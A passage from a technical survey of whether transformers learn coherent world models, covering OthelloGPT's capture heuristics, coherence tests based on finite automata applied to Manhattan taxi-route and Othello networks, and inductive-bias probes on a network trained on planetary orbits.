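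Two other observations fit the idea that the network combines many fallible rules. Some neurons respond mainly to the move number, which helps because nobody can play in a corner in the first few moves. The reading of a square also often changes back and forth between layers, as one would expect from conflicting rules, whereas there is no obvious reason why an exact algorithm would change its answer about a disc twice.

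### One heuristic on four squares

*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a case study that accompanies the post, traces one rule involving four squares in a line, from A4 on the edge of the board through B4 and C4 to D4. If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, a neuron in the second layer pushes the readings of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". "Yours" refers to the player who moved to A4, because the turn has now passed to the opponent.

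Suppose that player is Black and the line has no black discs beyond D4. Some moves in the table are legal only because they also capture along another line.

| B4, C4, D4 before the move | True contents afterwards | Effect of the heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| white, white, black | black, black, black | right |
| white, black, black | black, black, black | right |
| white, black, white | black, black, white | wrong about D4 |
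| black, white, black | black, white, black | wrong about C4 |
| white, white, white | white, white, white | wrong about all three |
| white, empty, white | white, empty, white | none, because C4 is empty |

The heuristic checks whether B4 and C4 are occupied, but the true rule depends on who owns them. The heuristic uses occupancy because the first layer has already computed it, while the owners are still uncertain. It works as often as it does because B4 and C4 both end up black whenever A4 captures along this line. The heuristic can be wrong about those two squares only when the capture happens along another line.

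The case study examined 50 games in which someone played A4. In six of them, at least one of B4 and C4 was empty at that point, and the neuron stayed inactive. It was active in the other 44. Both discs belonged to the player who had just moved in 37 of these, so the heuristic was right about B4 and C4 in 84% of the games where it applied. In the seven failures, the network took longer to settle on the right owner. In one, the probe's output for C4 was "yours" after the third layer, unclear after the fourth, and "mine" after the fifth.

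The case study also explains how the neuron stays inactive when B4 is empty. Three attention heads in the first layer pass on whether B4 appears earlier in the list. If it does not, another neuron becomes active and suppresses the heuristic. The study did not trace the corresponding check for C4. Even in the position where the analysis began, the whole rule accounted for only 20% to 25% of the change in the network's reading of C4.

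### Looking for the rules automatically

Maar tested the idea that individual neurons carry out captures. Each rule consisted of a direction, a number of discs to flip and the disc at the far end of the line. Maar matched neurons to rules by their average activity over 10,000 games. For each move, Maar set every neuron to its average activity except those matched to the applicable rules, and checked whether the network still recorded the same flips. The network did no better than when every neuron was set to its average, except in later layers, where many neurons had been left unchanged.

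Maar had expected the experiment to work and regards its failure as mild evidence against the bag of heuristics. But the test covered only one narrow kind of rule. The heuristic for A4, for example, wouldn't have qualified because it depends on whether squares are occupied. Maar also mentions that the threshold for matching neurons may have been too loose and that the code may contain a bug. The result does count against the simple version of the theory, in which a few dedicated neurons are enough to carry out each capture.

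Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, let a program propose the rules. Two of them, Karvonen and Rager, had also worked on the original post. The method has four steps:

1. Describe each position in 6,000 games by the contents of every square, the latest move and the discs it flipped.

2. For each neuron, fit a decision tree that predicts its activity from this description. The tree asks up to four yes-or-no questions in a row, such as "is E2 mine?"

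3. Collect the routes through the tree that end in high activity. Each route is a list of conditions joined by "and", and the neuron's rule joins the routes by "or".

4. Check how much of the neuron's activity the tree predicts.

In the sixth layer, the trees predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons (about 45%) with an R² above 0.7. The trees worked best in the sixth and seventh layers. When Singh and colleagues replaced the well-explained neurons with the outputs of their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed those neurons or set them to their average activity, performance dropped sharply. So the trees captured most of what these neurons contribute.

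The researchers ran a stricter test of whether a neuron's rule applies to the particular pattern it describes. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal. They switched off the neurons for the first pattern, then compared positions where only that pattern made the move legal with positions where only the second did.

| Effect on the move | Legal through the first pattern | Legal through the second pattern |
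|---|---|---|
| Average drop in probability, all 60 squares | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Probability fell below 1% of its original value, all 60 squares | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| The same, 48 squares away from the centre | 7.7% | 0.8% |
| Probability fell below 10% of its original value, 48 squares | 34.4% | 7.9% |

Switching off the neurons mostly affects the right pattern, but the move usually keeps more than a tenth of its probability. Singh and colleagues conclude that they are missing other mechanisms. One likely reason is that the trees are too shallow. Confirming that a move traps three discs takes five questions, one each for the empty square, the three discs and the disc at the far end. Trees with four questions can fully describe only the 596 of 1,036 patterns that have one or two trapped discs. The method would also miss rules spread over several neurons, because it examines one neuron at a time.

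### One network with several sets of rules

When a network is trained on a single game, it is hard to tell whether the update rule is separate from the board. Chawla and colleagues trained networks on equal mixtures of two games, which makes this easier to tell. In one Othello variant, NoMidFlip, players turn over only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. The rule for legal moves is the same as in Othello, and the updates differ only when a move traps three or more discs in a line. The same list of moves can therefore be legal in both games but lead to different boards.

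The network trained on this mixture used nearly the same directions for both boards, with cosine similarities of about 0.95 in the early and late layers. The directions for "empty" were almost identical. Those for "mine" and "yours" were least similar on the squares where the two games most often differ. The network thus uses one representation for what the boards share and extra capacity for those squares.

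A probe can read no more about which game is being played from the first four layers than from the raw list of moves. From the fifth layer on, it can estimate the probability of each game with about 90% accuracy. Chawla and colleagues traced this to the feed-forward part of the fourth layer and a single attention head in the fifth. The fourth layer writes a signal on exactly those squares whose contents would differ between the two games.

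They could also control which rule the network followed. When a list of moves fit both games, moves legal only in ordinary Othello normally received 48% of the probability that the network gave to moves legal in just one game. Steering the components they had identified raised this share to 68% or lowered it to 1%. Adding the direction for NoMidFlip in the fifth layer changed the predicted moves but hardly affected the readings of the NoMidFlip board. The network seems to carry both results for the disputed squares and use one of them, rather than selecting a rule first.

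The network does the opposite when the games are very different. In DelFlank, where players delete trapped discs, almost any random game soon becomes illegal in Othello. Of the 20 million DelFlank training games, about 19,500 should still be legal in both games after five moves, and only 19 after ten. A longer list of moves that is legal in both therefore almost certainly comes from Othello. On such lists, probes in the fifth layer read the Othello board with 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with only 67%. Steering worked only in the second or third layer, and even there it raised the DelFlank figure to no more than 77%. Anyone using this network to predict what would happen under the less likely rules would be relying on a board that it had largely stopped computing.

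Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure of whether the network chooses the right game. When Chawla and colleagues disabled the components that make this choice for the first pair of games, the share of probability on legal moves fell only from 99.9% to 96.4%. But the share on moves legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1.15%. The experiments used one size of network and only equal mixtures of two games, so larger networks with many sets of rules may work differently.

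### Whether a thousand local rules are readable

Othello's capture rule takes a few lines of code, but Othello-GPT's version is spread over 16,384 neurons. One reply to the bag-of-heuristics post argues that the network could still be running an algorithm. Fast circuits for adding numbers consist of simple logical operations, none of which looks like addition, and a compiled program that checks for legal moves also performs a long series of local checks. The reply suggests borrowing a test from the theory of circuits, which counts a large collection of checks as one algorithm if a short description generates all of them.

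The 1,036 patterns for legal moves pass this test easily, because a single sentence about squares, directions and trapped discs is enough to generate them all. The network's neurons for legal moves match these patterns quite well. Another reply points out that repeating the same check for every square may also be close to the best a network of this shape can do.

The neurons that update the board fit the test less well than those that check for legal moves. No statement of Othello's rules would generate "if B4 and C4 are occupied, give all three discs to the player who moved". The difference probably arises because the legal-move neurons are mostly in later layers, where the network has nearly finished computing the board and can check it exactly, while the capture neurons have to start before the network has settled who owns each disc. Unfortunately, the update rule is harder to read than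 the rule for legal moves, and it is the one that a user who wants a simulator needs most.

How useful the rules are also depends on what readers want to do with them. Singh and colleagues provide a tool that takes a pattern on the board and returns the neurons whose trees respond to it. This could help explain why the network treats a particular move as legal. Predicting whether it will miss a particular capture is much harder, because that depends on the combined effect of many rules. Someone who read only the A4 heuristic would have predicted seven wrong boards, but later layers corrected them all. *The Heuristics Hypothesis*, a forum essay that recommends treating heuristics as the basic unit of interpretability, claims that networks generalise by combining heuristics in ways they have not seen in training. If so, even a complete list of rules would leave a reader unsure how the network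 will handle unfamiliar positions.

People can write a compact update themselves in terms of the network's own representation. Lee and colleagues do this with the table B, the square vectors r and the label vectors f from their probe. To change what several squares contain, one adds

ΔB = Σ r(f_new − f_old)ᵀ

with one term for each square, and converts the result back into activations. The network's predicted moves then matched the edited board almost without error, even when several squares changed at once. This is a favourable result, since the researchers tried every combination of ten strengths for each test case, and each extra square multiplies the number of combinations by ten. An ordinary move changes the label of every disc it does not capture, so it would need far more terms than such a search could handle. The formula also leaves open which discs a move captures, and a person or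 program that knows the rules of Othello has to supply that.

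## Testing whether the learned world model is coherent

A network's world model is coherent if the network treats two histories alike exactly when they lead to the same state. The model may be coherent even if its update rule is hard to read. Researchers can test for coherence without finding the update rule or looking at the network's activations, by comparing the continuations it predicts after different histories. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) designed such tests in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* and applied them to taxi routes, Othello and logic puzzles.

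### States and what can follow them

The tests cover situations that a finite automaton can describe. A finite automaton has a finite set of states, including a start state, and a rule for how each action updates the state. Here, the actions are tokens. An invalid token leads to a reject state, which has no way out. Othello is a finite automaton whose tokens are moves and whose states are positions, including whose turn it is.

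The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, identifies states by what can follow them. Two histories are equivalent if the same continuations are valid after both. A finite automaton can describe a set of valid sequences exactly when there are finitely many groups of equivalent histories. The smallest such automaton has one state for each group, so for any two states, some continuation is valid from one but not the other. This makes the theorem suitable for testing networks, because the researcher doesn't need to know where or how the network stores its state.

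Vafa and colleagues count a network as having recovered the automaton if, after every history, it gives a positive probability to exactly the valid continuations. They prove that this happens if and only if the network is right about every next token. The usual test checks whether a network's next move is legal. The proof supports this test only for networks that make no mistakes, and a network that is nearly always right about the next token may have almost no information about the state.

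They show this with a variant of Connect-4, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the whole board is full. A move is valid if its column still has room. Suppose the board has 1,000 rows and a model picks a column at random, ignoring all earlier moves. The state is the number of discs in each column, from 0 to 1,000, so the share of states with no full column is (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3%. Every move is valid in those states, so the model is right on more than 99% of states without representing anything about the board.

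Two states may also differ only in which moves are possible many turns later. Suppose each column holds 1,000 discs, board P has 10 discs in the first column, board Q has 11, and the other columns match. Any sequence of up to 989 moves that is possible on P is also possible on Q. The shortest sequence that separates the boards is 990 consecutive discs in the first column, which fits on P but is one too many for Q. Comparing only single next moves on P and Q would never reveal that a network confuses them.

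### Compression and distinction

For two states q₁ and q₂, the boundary is the set of shortest continuations that are valid from q₁ but not from q₂. "Shortest" means that the continuation separates the states only at its last token. The network has a boundary of its own for any two histories s₁ and s₂, made up of the shortest continuations that it accepts after s₁ but not after s₂. Two scores compare the boundaries:

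- Boundary recall is the share of the true boundary that the network also accepts after s₁ and rejects after s₂.
- Boundary precision is the share of the network's boundary that really is valid from q₁ and invalid from q₂.

The distinction test uses histories that lead to different states and reports both precision and recall. The compression test uses two histories that lead to the same state. The true boundary is then empty, so recall is undefined and any continuation in the network's boundary is an error. Precision is 1 if the network's boundary is empty and 0 otherwise. The researchers then average over many states.

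A network has to pass both the compression and distinction tests. The random Connect-4 model gets a perfect compression score because it accepts the same continuations after any history, but its distinction recall is zero. A model that treated every history as a new situation would pass the distinction test but fail the compression test.

Real networks give every token some probability, so the test needs a rule for when a network accepts a continuation. Vafa and colleagues require every token in it to have a probability above a threshold ε, which they set at 0.01. They can't check all possible continuations, so for compression they sample 30 complete ones after one history in a pair and check the probability of each token when the same continuations follow the other history. The pair fails if any token falls below the threshold. More samples could only reveal more failures, so the reported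 score is an upper bound.

### Taxi rides in Manhattan

In the main experiment, the researchers trained networks on turn-by-turn directions to test whether the networks would recover a street map. They matched the pickups and drop-offs of taxi rides from early 2014 to a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives an origin and a destination, followed by compass directions such as "N" or "SW" and an end token. The state is the current intersection and the destination, so the automaton has about 21 million states (4,580² + 1).

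They built three training sets: 2.9 million shortest paths, 31 million paths that are shortest once random traffic delays are added to the streets, and 91 million random walks. For each set, they trained a 12-layer transformer with 89 million parameters and a 48-layer one with 1.5 billion, and kept whichever predicted unseen routes better. This was the smaller network for shortest paths and the larger one for the other two sets.

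Between 96% and 99% of the networks' routes for unseen pairs of places were valid, and 97% of the shortest-path network's routes were the shortest possible. A linear probe on the last layer could usually identify the current intersection.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Intersection read by probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
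| Shortest paths with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| None (random weights) | 3% | 10% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first column is rounded, and no network was perfect. The contrast is clearest for the random-walk network. A probe read the current location from this network correctly 99% of the time, and the network distinguished different states almost perfectly. Yet for half of the states, it accepted some continuation after one route and rejected it after another route to the same intersection with the same destination. Its compression score was 100% when continuations were only one token long, so a test of the next turn would have missed the problem.

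The low scores of the shortest-path network are harder to interpret. It learned from routes that never include a legal turn leading the wrong way, so even a perfect predictor of those routes would give many legal turns a probability near zero. Its distinction recall would be low even if its map were correct. This explanation hardly applies to the network trained on random walks, because a random walk can take any street.

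### Drawing the network's map

To see what kind of city the networks' routes imply, Vafa and colleagues sampled routes for 6,400 random pairs of places and tried to draw a map on which those routes would be possible. Their procedure favours the network:

1. Keep all the real intersections in their real places.

2. Follow each route and draw the real street wherever one exists in the stated direction.

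3. Where none exists, draw a new street in that direction. Of the nearby intersections it could lead to, choose the one that makes the most of the following turns possible.

4. Give up on the route if the intersection already has its maximum of four streets.

The map for the random-walk network contains streets that could not exist. Some are labeled "northwest" but run east, and others would need flyovers to cross the streets below. Even with these streets, the procedure failed to fit 1,987 of the 6,400 routes.

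A network with the right map might also produce strange streets if it made occasional errors. As a control, the researchers took valid routes and changed a direction at random in 20% of them, matching the share of the network's routes that were invalid. The resulting map was much closer to the real one than the map built from the network's routes. The network's errors must therefore follow some pattern, but this comparison can't show whether the network has the wrong map or has the right map and loses track of its position.

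### Detours

The researchers also tested the networks on detours. At each turn, with a set probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn from which the destination could still be reached. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
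| Shortest paths with traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

Shortest paths in the data average about 39 turns, so at a detour rate of 1%, only about a third of the rides should include a detour (0.99³⁹ ≈ 0.68 should have none). The drop from 99% to 69% therefore suggests that a single unexpected turn was enough to ruin almost every ride in which it happened. A simulator would continue from the new intersection.

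The random-walk network handled detours far better, although its compression score was only 0.50. Random detours made no noticeable difference until they occurred on half of all turns, and even then the difference was small. When the researchers instead chose the legal turn that the network ranked lowest, the share of valid routes fell to 93% with detours on 50% of turns, and to 51% with detours on 75%. The training data seems to matter a great deal, since random walks already contain the kind of wandering that detours cause.

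### Othello

Li and colleagues had trained one Othello network on random games and another on championship games, and Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on both. They simulated 1,000 random games and picked boards that at least two games had reached by different move sequences. These must be mostly early boards, because random games soon diverge, but the continuations the researchers sampled ran to the end of the game.

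| Network | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid games, 1% detours | Valid games, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 66% | 5% |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 97% |

The network trained on random games passes every test. Even when random legal moves replaced half of its own, 99% of its games stayed valid. Thousands of local, fallible rules can evidently produce coherent behaviour, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use the network's internal board.

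The championship network fails, but its compression score probably overstates the problem. Two lists of moves can lead to the same board but reveal different things about the players. Karvonen's chess networks tracked player strength, and a network that does this should predict different moves for strong and weak players in the same position. If it gives a legal but poor move a probability of 2% in one case and 0.5% in the other, it fails the test even though it is predicting correctly. The detours are fairer evidence because a move's legality doesn't depend on who is playing, and the championship network did almost as badly on them as the shortest-path taxi network.

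### Logic puzzles in 2024

Vafa and colleagues also tested eight language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. The state is the set of seating arrangements that fit all the statements so far. For example, "A is in seat 1, B is in seat 2" and "A is in seat 1, C is two seats away from A" both leave only the order A, B, C. A language model with a coherent world model should therefore accept or reject any further statement, such as "B is next to C", the same way after either pair.

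The researchers could not see token probabilities for all of these models. They asked each model whether a new statement was possible, let it reason step by step, and tried only five statements per state.

| Model | Puzzles solved | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 77% | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 85% | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 98% | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 88% | 0.35 | 0.57 |
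| Qwen 1.5 (72B) | 88% | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 98% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83% | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 0.21 | 0.56 |

GPT-4 solved all the puzzles in which the statements fixed every seat, yet in about four out of five states it judged the same further statement differently depending on how the earlier statements described the situation. The paper is inconsistent about the best compression score. Its main text gives a ceiling of 40% and an appendix gives 0.35, but the table has 0.53 for the larger Qwen model.

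These models are several generations old, and their scores are little evidence of how the language models of 2026 would perform. The more lasting result is that a model can solve a puzzle completely without treating equivalent descriptions alike.

### A good map and a lost taxi

*World Modeling in Transformers* examined the activations of the same random-walk taxi network and found a much better map than the network's routes suggest. For each intersection, the researchers averaged the activations over many visits and subtracted the overall average to get a direction. Using these directions in the 18th of 48 layers, they identified the taxi's current intersection 99.7% of the time.

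The network also uses this information. In 200 test scenes, the researchers subtracted the direction for the taxi's intersection and added the one for a different intersection, one turn away from the destination. The network then chose the turn that leads from the new intersection to the destination 93% of the time. It chose that turn 8% of the time with random intersections and never without an edit.

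To look for streets, they added an intersection's direction to the activations, gave the network a move, and recorded which intersection's direction grew the most. The correct intersection ranked first for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and in the top five for 93.3%. Linear probes that predict the next intersection from the current activations and a move were right 89.2% of the time at intersections left out of their training. These results would be hard to explain if the network had no map. But a map extracted by the first method would have about 2,100 streets leading to the wrong intersection, so it could not yet replace the original map.

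The network's map is good, but its routes still go wrong because the directions it uses to represent intersections overlap. It stores 4,516 of these directions in a small part of its residual stream, where 244 dimensions account for 90% of their variation. When the signal for the taxi's true location is weak, another intersection's signal can become the strongest, and the network may then choose a turn that is legal there but illegal where the taxi actually is. This happens mostly when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such states are almost absent in training. On routes between random places, they make up only 5.4% of states but account for 57.4% of the rides that leave the streets.

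Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions, so the most likely confusions still lead to a legal next turn. This helps explain why networks do so well on tests of the next turn. The inductive bias probe, a later test of how networks carry their knowledge over to new tasks, also gave evidence of this kind of grouping.

The network can often recover because it updates the taxi's location from recent ones instead of recomputing it from the whole list of moves. When the researchers removed location information from all earlier positions in the sequence, accuracy on rides of 27 to 34 moves fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. When they left the last six positions intact, accuracy was 91.7%. In this respect, the taxi network is closer to a simulator than Othello-GPT is, though an error in one location can also spread to the next.

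### Where the compression failures arise

*World Modeling in Transformers* examined 146 pairs of routes that lead to the same intersection. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, the researchers could read the correct intersection from the network at the end of both routes. The failures apparently arise later, as the network follows the long continuations, which offers another explanation for the compression score of 0.50.

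They checked this by keeping 60 pairs of 12-move routes fixed and changing only the destination. The location stayed readable in 419 of 420 cases, but the compression score fell steeply as the destination moved away:

| Moves to the destination | Typical length of continuation | Illegal moves per 1,000 | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 17 | 0.06 | 0.98 |
| 5–11 | 43 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 12–20 | 62 | 0.11 | 0.93 |
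| 21–30 | 72 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| 31–45 | 83 | 1.18 | 0.70 |
| 46–60 | 86 | 4.45 | 0.40 |
| 61–99 | 85 | 9.18 | 0.17 |

Longer continuations give the network more chances to fail, but length can't fully explain the lower scores. In the last three rows, the continuations have almost the same length, yet the score falls from 0.70 to 0.17 and illegal moves become eight times as common.

The researchers then added the correct intersection's direction after every move. Compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and the share of rides that reached their destination despite constant adversarial detours rose from 63% to 72%. The network therefore does better when it is given its correct location after every move, though many failures remain. Supplying that location requires a program that tracks the taxi on the real map, which is already a simulator.

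The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. A compression score of 0.50 means that the network's predictions over a long ride can depend on how the ride began, not that it has the wrong location for half of all states. An inspector can rely on the probe to find out where the taxi is now, but running the network forward to check a plan brings in the network's errors, whether they come from its map or from how it uses the map.

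### Training networks to be more coherent

Ordinary training does not reward a network for summarising the past in one place, because attention can always look back at earlier tokens. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) added such a reward in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. During training, a small second network receives the transformer's last-layer activations and the next token, and predicts the activations that follow, just as an update rule computes the next state from the current state and an input. They prove that if this prediction and the usual next-token prediction both become perfect, the activations at each step must contain everything about the past that matters for predicting the future.

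They trained new networks on the Manhattan random walks, going through the data six times instead of once:

| Training method | Valid routes | Compression | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85% |
| Several tokens ahead | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95% |
| Next token and next activations | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95% |

Longer training alone may explain much of the difference between 0.50 and 0.65, although the networks also differ in other ways. Predicting activations helped further, but the network still failed on more than a quarter of the states. *World Modeling in Transformers* compared the same two objectives, predicting only the next token and predicting activations as well, and found an even smaller gain, from 0.52 to 0.56.

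Training a model to predict several tokens ahead leads it to represent histories that share a future more similarly, but it can also teach false shortcuts. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) show this in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* with two routes, A–C–E and B–D–E. A simple linear model that learns to predict one step ahead strengthens only the steps it has seen. Because C and D both lead to E, a model that also learns to predict two steps ahead strengthens the step from A to D, which never occurs.

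They also measured how similarly transformers represent histories that share a position and a goal. On artificial street networks with 100 intersections, a transformer trained to predict single next steps represented such histories with an average cosine similarity of only 0.22, where 1 means identical directions. Training it to predict four steps ahead raised this to 0.32, and tying its predictions to its own later activations raised it to 0.38. These transformers reached about 97% accuracy, so a transformer evidently does not need one fixed representation for each state to produce good routes.

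Coherence is much easier to achieve when the network writes down its state. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on automata with 60 states, and the transformers wrote out the new state after each step. The simplest automaton works like the minute hand of a clock, where adding 50 minutes to minute 20 gives minute 10. The researchers adapted the compression and distinction metrics to neurons, measuring whether the same neurons are active whenever the same state results and whether different neurons are active for different states. Both scores were close to 100%.

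At each step, this transformer only has to combine the last written state with the next input, and there are only 3,600 such combinations. This is much easier than tracking a taxi through a long list of turns. The result still suggests that having a network write down the state, and checking what it writes, could be a practical way to get a coherent substitute for a simulator.

### How much depends on the threshold

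The compression test can fail a pair over a small difference in probability and pass one with a large difference. If a legal turn has a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after another, the pair fails because the probabilities fall on opposite sides of the threshold. If they are 90% and 40%, it passes. The test is also very strict about rare failures. If, in every pair, each of the 30 continuations had an independent 2.3% chance of crossing the threshold, about half of the pairs would fail, because 0.977³⁰ is about 0.50.

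Vafa and colleagues repeated the Manhattan tests with other thresholds. These are the results for the random-walk network:

| Threshold ε | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

The 0.46 comes from a separate run and is within the margin of error of 0.50. A very low threshold makes the network accept almost anything, so it compresses well but no longer distinguishes states. They conclude that the network is incoherent at every setting, which is correct if coherence means passing all three tests. But it comes fairly close at 0.0001, and that result alone would give a much better impression than the result at 0.01 alone. Other acceptance rules, such as taking the network's few most probable tokens, did not produce a full pass either.

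### Beyond automata, and whether full coherence is necessary

Vafa and colleagues say the main limitation of their tests is that they apply only to finite automata, though they expect the basic ideas to carry over to richer settings. The tests also need a program with access to the true states, so they can't be used for most of what language models write about. *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that automata have explicit, separate states, whereas the corresponding relations in language models are continuous and spread over many activations. For example, two descriptions of a negotiation may be nearly equivalent, and it isn't clear how differently a coherent model should continue them.

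Whether a world model needs to be fully coherent depends on its use. Chu and colleagues define the value of a world model by the quality of the decisions it makes possible. By this standard, the shortest-path network is an excellent route planner for drivers who stay on the route, despite its compression score of 0.10, but it is useless for a driver who might meet a closed road. The random-walk network could serve as a simulator for short trips, since its compression score was between 0.93 and 1.00 when the destination was at most 20 moves away.

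A user could look for a range like this in another network and stay within it. But the scores are averages over randomly chosen states, and a planner that searches for the best outcome may find the states where the network is wrong. Researchers can look for such states deliberately, as *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) does with adversarial chess sequences.

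## Testing whether the learned world model carries over to new tasks

The coherence tests only check how a network continues sequences of the kind it trained on. Someone with a simulator can also use it to answer new questions about the state, such as who holds more of the edge in Othello, or how strongly the Sun pulls on a planet. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), whose team included three of the researchers behind the earlier coherence tests, examines whether a network's world model helps with such questions. The team fine-tuned trained networks on new tasks, which means they continued each network's training on a small new dataset.

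### The inductive bias probe

A few examples always fit more than one rule, so a learner has to choose among them. Its tendency to favor certain rules over others is called its inductive bias. A network that has learned a world model should favor rules that depend on the state of the world it models.

To test this, Vafa and colleagues toss a coin for each state and label it 0 or 1. They fine-tune the network on 100 labelled histories, then ask it to label histories it has not seen. They do this 100 times, with new coin tosses and a fresh copy of the network each time. Since many ways of filling the gaps are allowed, they don't score accuracy. Instead they compare the network's answers for pairs of histories:

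- R-IB (respecting state) is how often two histories get the same answer when they lead to the same state.
- D-IB (distinguishing state) is one minus how often two histories get the same answer when they lead to different states.

They rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is the score of an uninformative model.

Suppose an agent starts at position 1 on a line, where R is a step to the right and L a step to the left. The histories R and RRL both end at position 2, and RR ends at position 3. The examples give labels for R and RR, and the network has to label RRL. One network goes by the position, while another just counts the Rs:

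| Label for R | Label for RR | Answer for RRL, by position | Answer for RRL, by counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first network always gives RRL and R the same answer, so its R-IB is perfect. It gives RRL and RR the same answer half the time, which is also correct, because two coin flips match half the time. The counting network gives RRL and R the same answer only half the time and always gives RRL and RR the same answer, so it scores 0 on both measures for these pairs.

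When the answers are numbers, the researchers measure how similar two histories look to the fine-tuned networks with

I(x, x′) = −E[(m(x) − m(x′))²]

where m(x) is a network's prediction for history x and E averages over the datasets. They compare the result with that of an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state.

### Good orbits, bad forces

Kepler could predict planets' positions because he had found that their orbits are ellipses. Newton's law of gravitation explains why the orbits are ellipses, and it can also be used to solve problems that Kepler's geometry can't. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network trained on orbits would learn Newton's law.

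They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, recorded the positions at intervals of a week or six months, and converted each coordinate into one of 7,000 tokens. A transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on the resulting 20 billion tokens, predicted orbits with an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller at 100 steps.

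In the probe, by contrast, the networks fine-tuned on new tasks often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. The tasks were linear functions of the state, which consists of the masses and the relative positions and velocities.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force, which Newton's law gives as F = Gm₁m₂/r². They first used the orbits of the eight planets in our solar system, giving the network the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly. Next they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 9,000 simulated systems with one planet each. They drew five samples of 1,000 predictions and searched each sample for a short formula that fit the numbers, a method called symbolic regression.

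| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas omit the distance, and none contains both masses. The same search recovered Newton's law every time when run on the predictions of an oracle that looked up the two most similar states in the training data.

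Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. That reading seems too literal, because all five samples came from one fine-tuned network. The formulas probably differ because the search was fitting noise. They are good evidence that the predictions don't follow Newton's law, but little evidence of what the network does instead.

The oracle also had an unfair advantage because it received the masses. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so the network could barely have inferred it from the positions. The researchers partly made up for this by including two labelled points from every test system in the fine-tuning data. The test on our own solar system avoids the problem because they divided the forces in each orbit by the largest one, which cancels the masses, and the network still failed. It also failed when they trained it on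 pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the search returned m₁/exp(r).

A small comparison covered three general language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions from each of five solar systems, with the force given at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt described a planet orbiting the Sun but did not say that the numbers were forces. Within one system, only the distance changes, so a model could have found each missing force by multiplying a known force by its squared distance and dividing by the new squared distance. Most of the predictions were poor, although the formulas fitted to them were simpler than those fitted to the orbit network's predictions. With five systems and no fine-tuning, this is weak evidence even about these models, and it doesn't show how their successors would do.

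### Were the data or the tokens to blame?

Different force laws can produce the same orbit. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) compares gravity with a spring-like force that grows in proportion to distance. If both have strength 1 at radius 1, a planet circling at that radius with speed 1 follows the same path under either law, so even an endless, perfect recording of its orbit would not be enough to tell which law applies. The laws do differ if the planet starts at rest at radius 2, where gravity pulls it inward with strength 1/4 and the spring-like force with strength 2.

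The orbit network's training data ruled out the spring law, so this does not explain its failure. Most of the training orbits were ellipses with the Sun at a focus, whereas the spring law would put the Sun at the centre.

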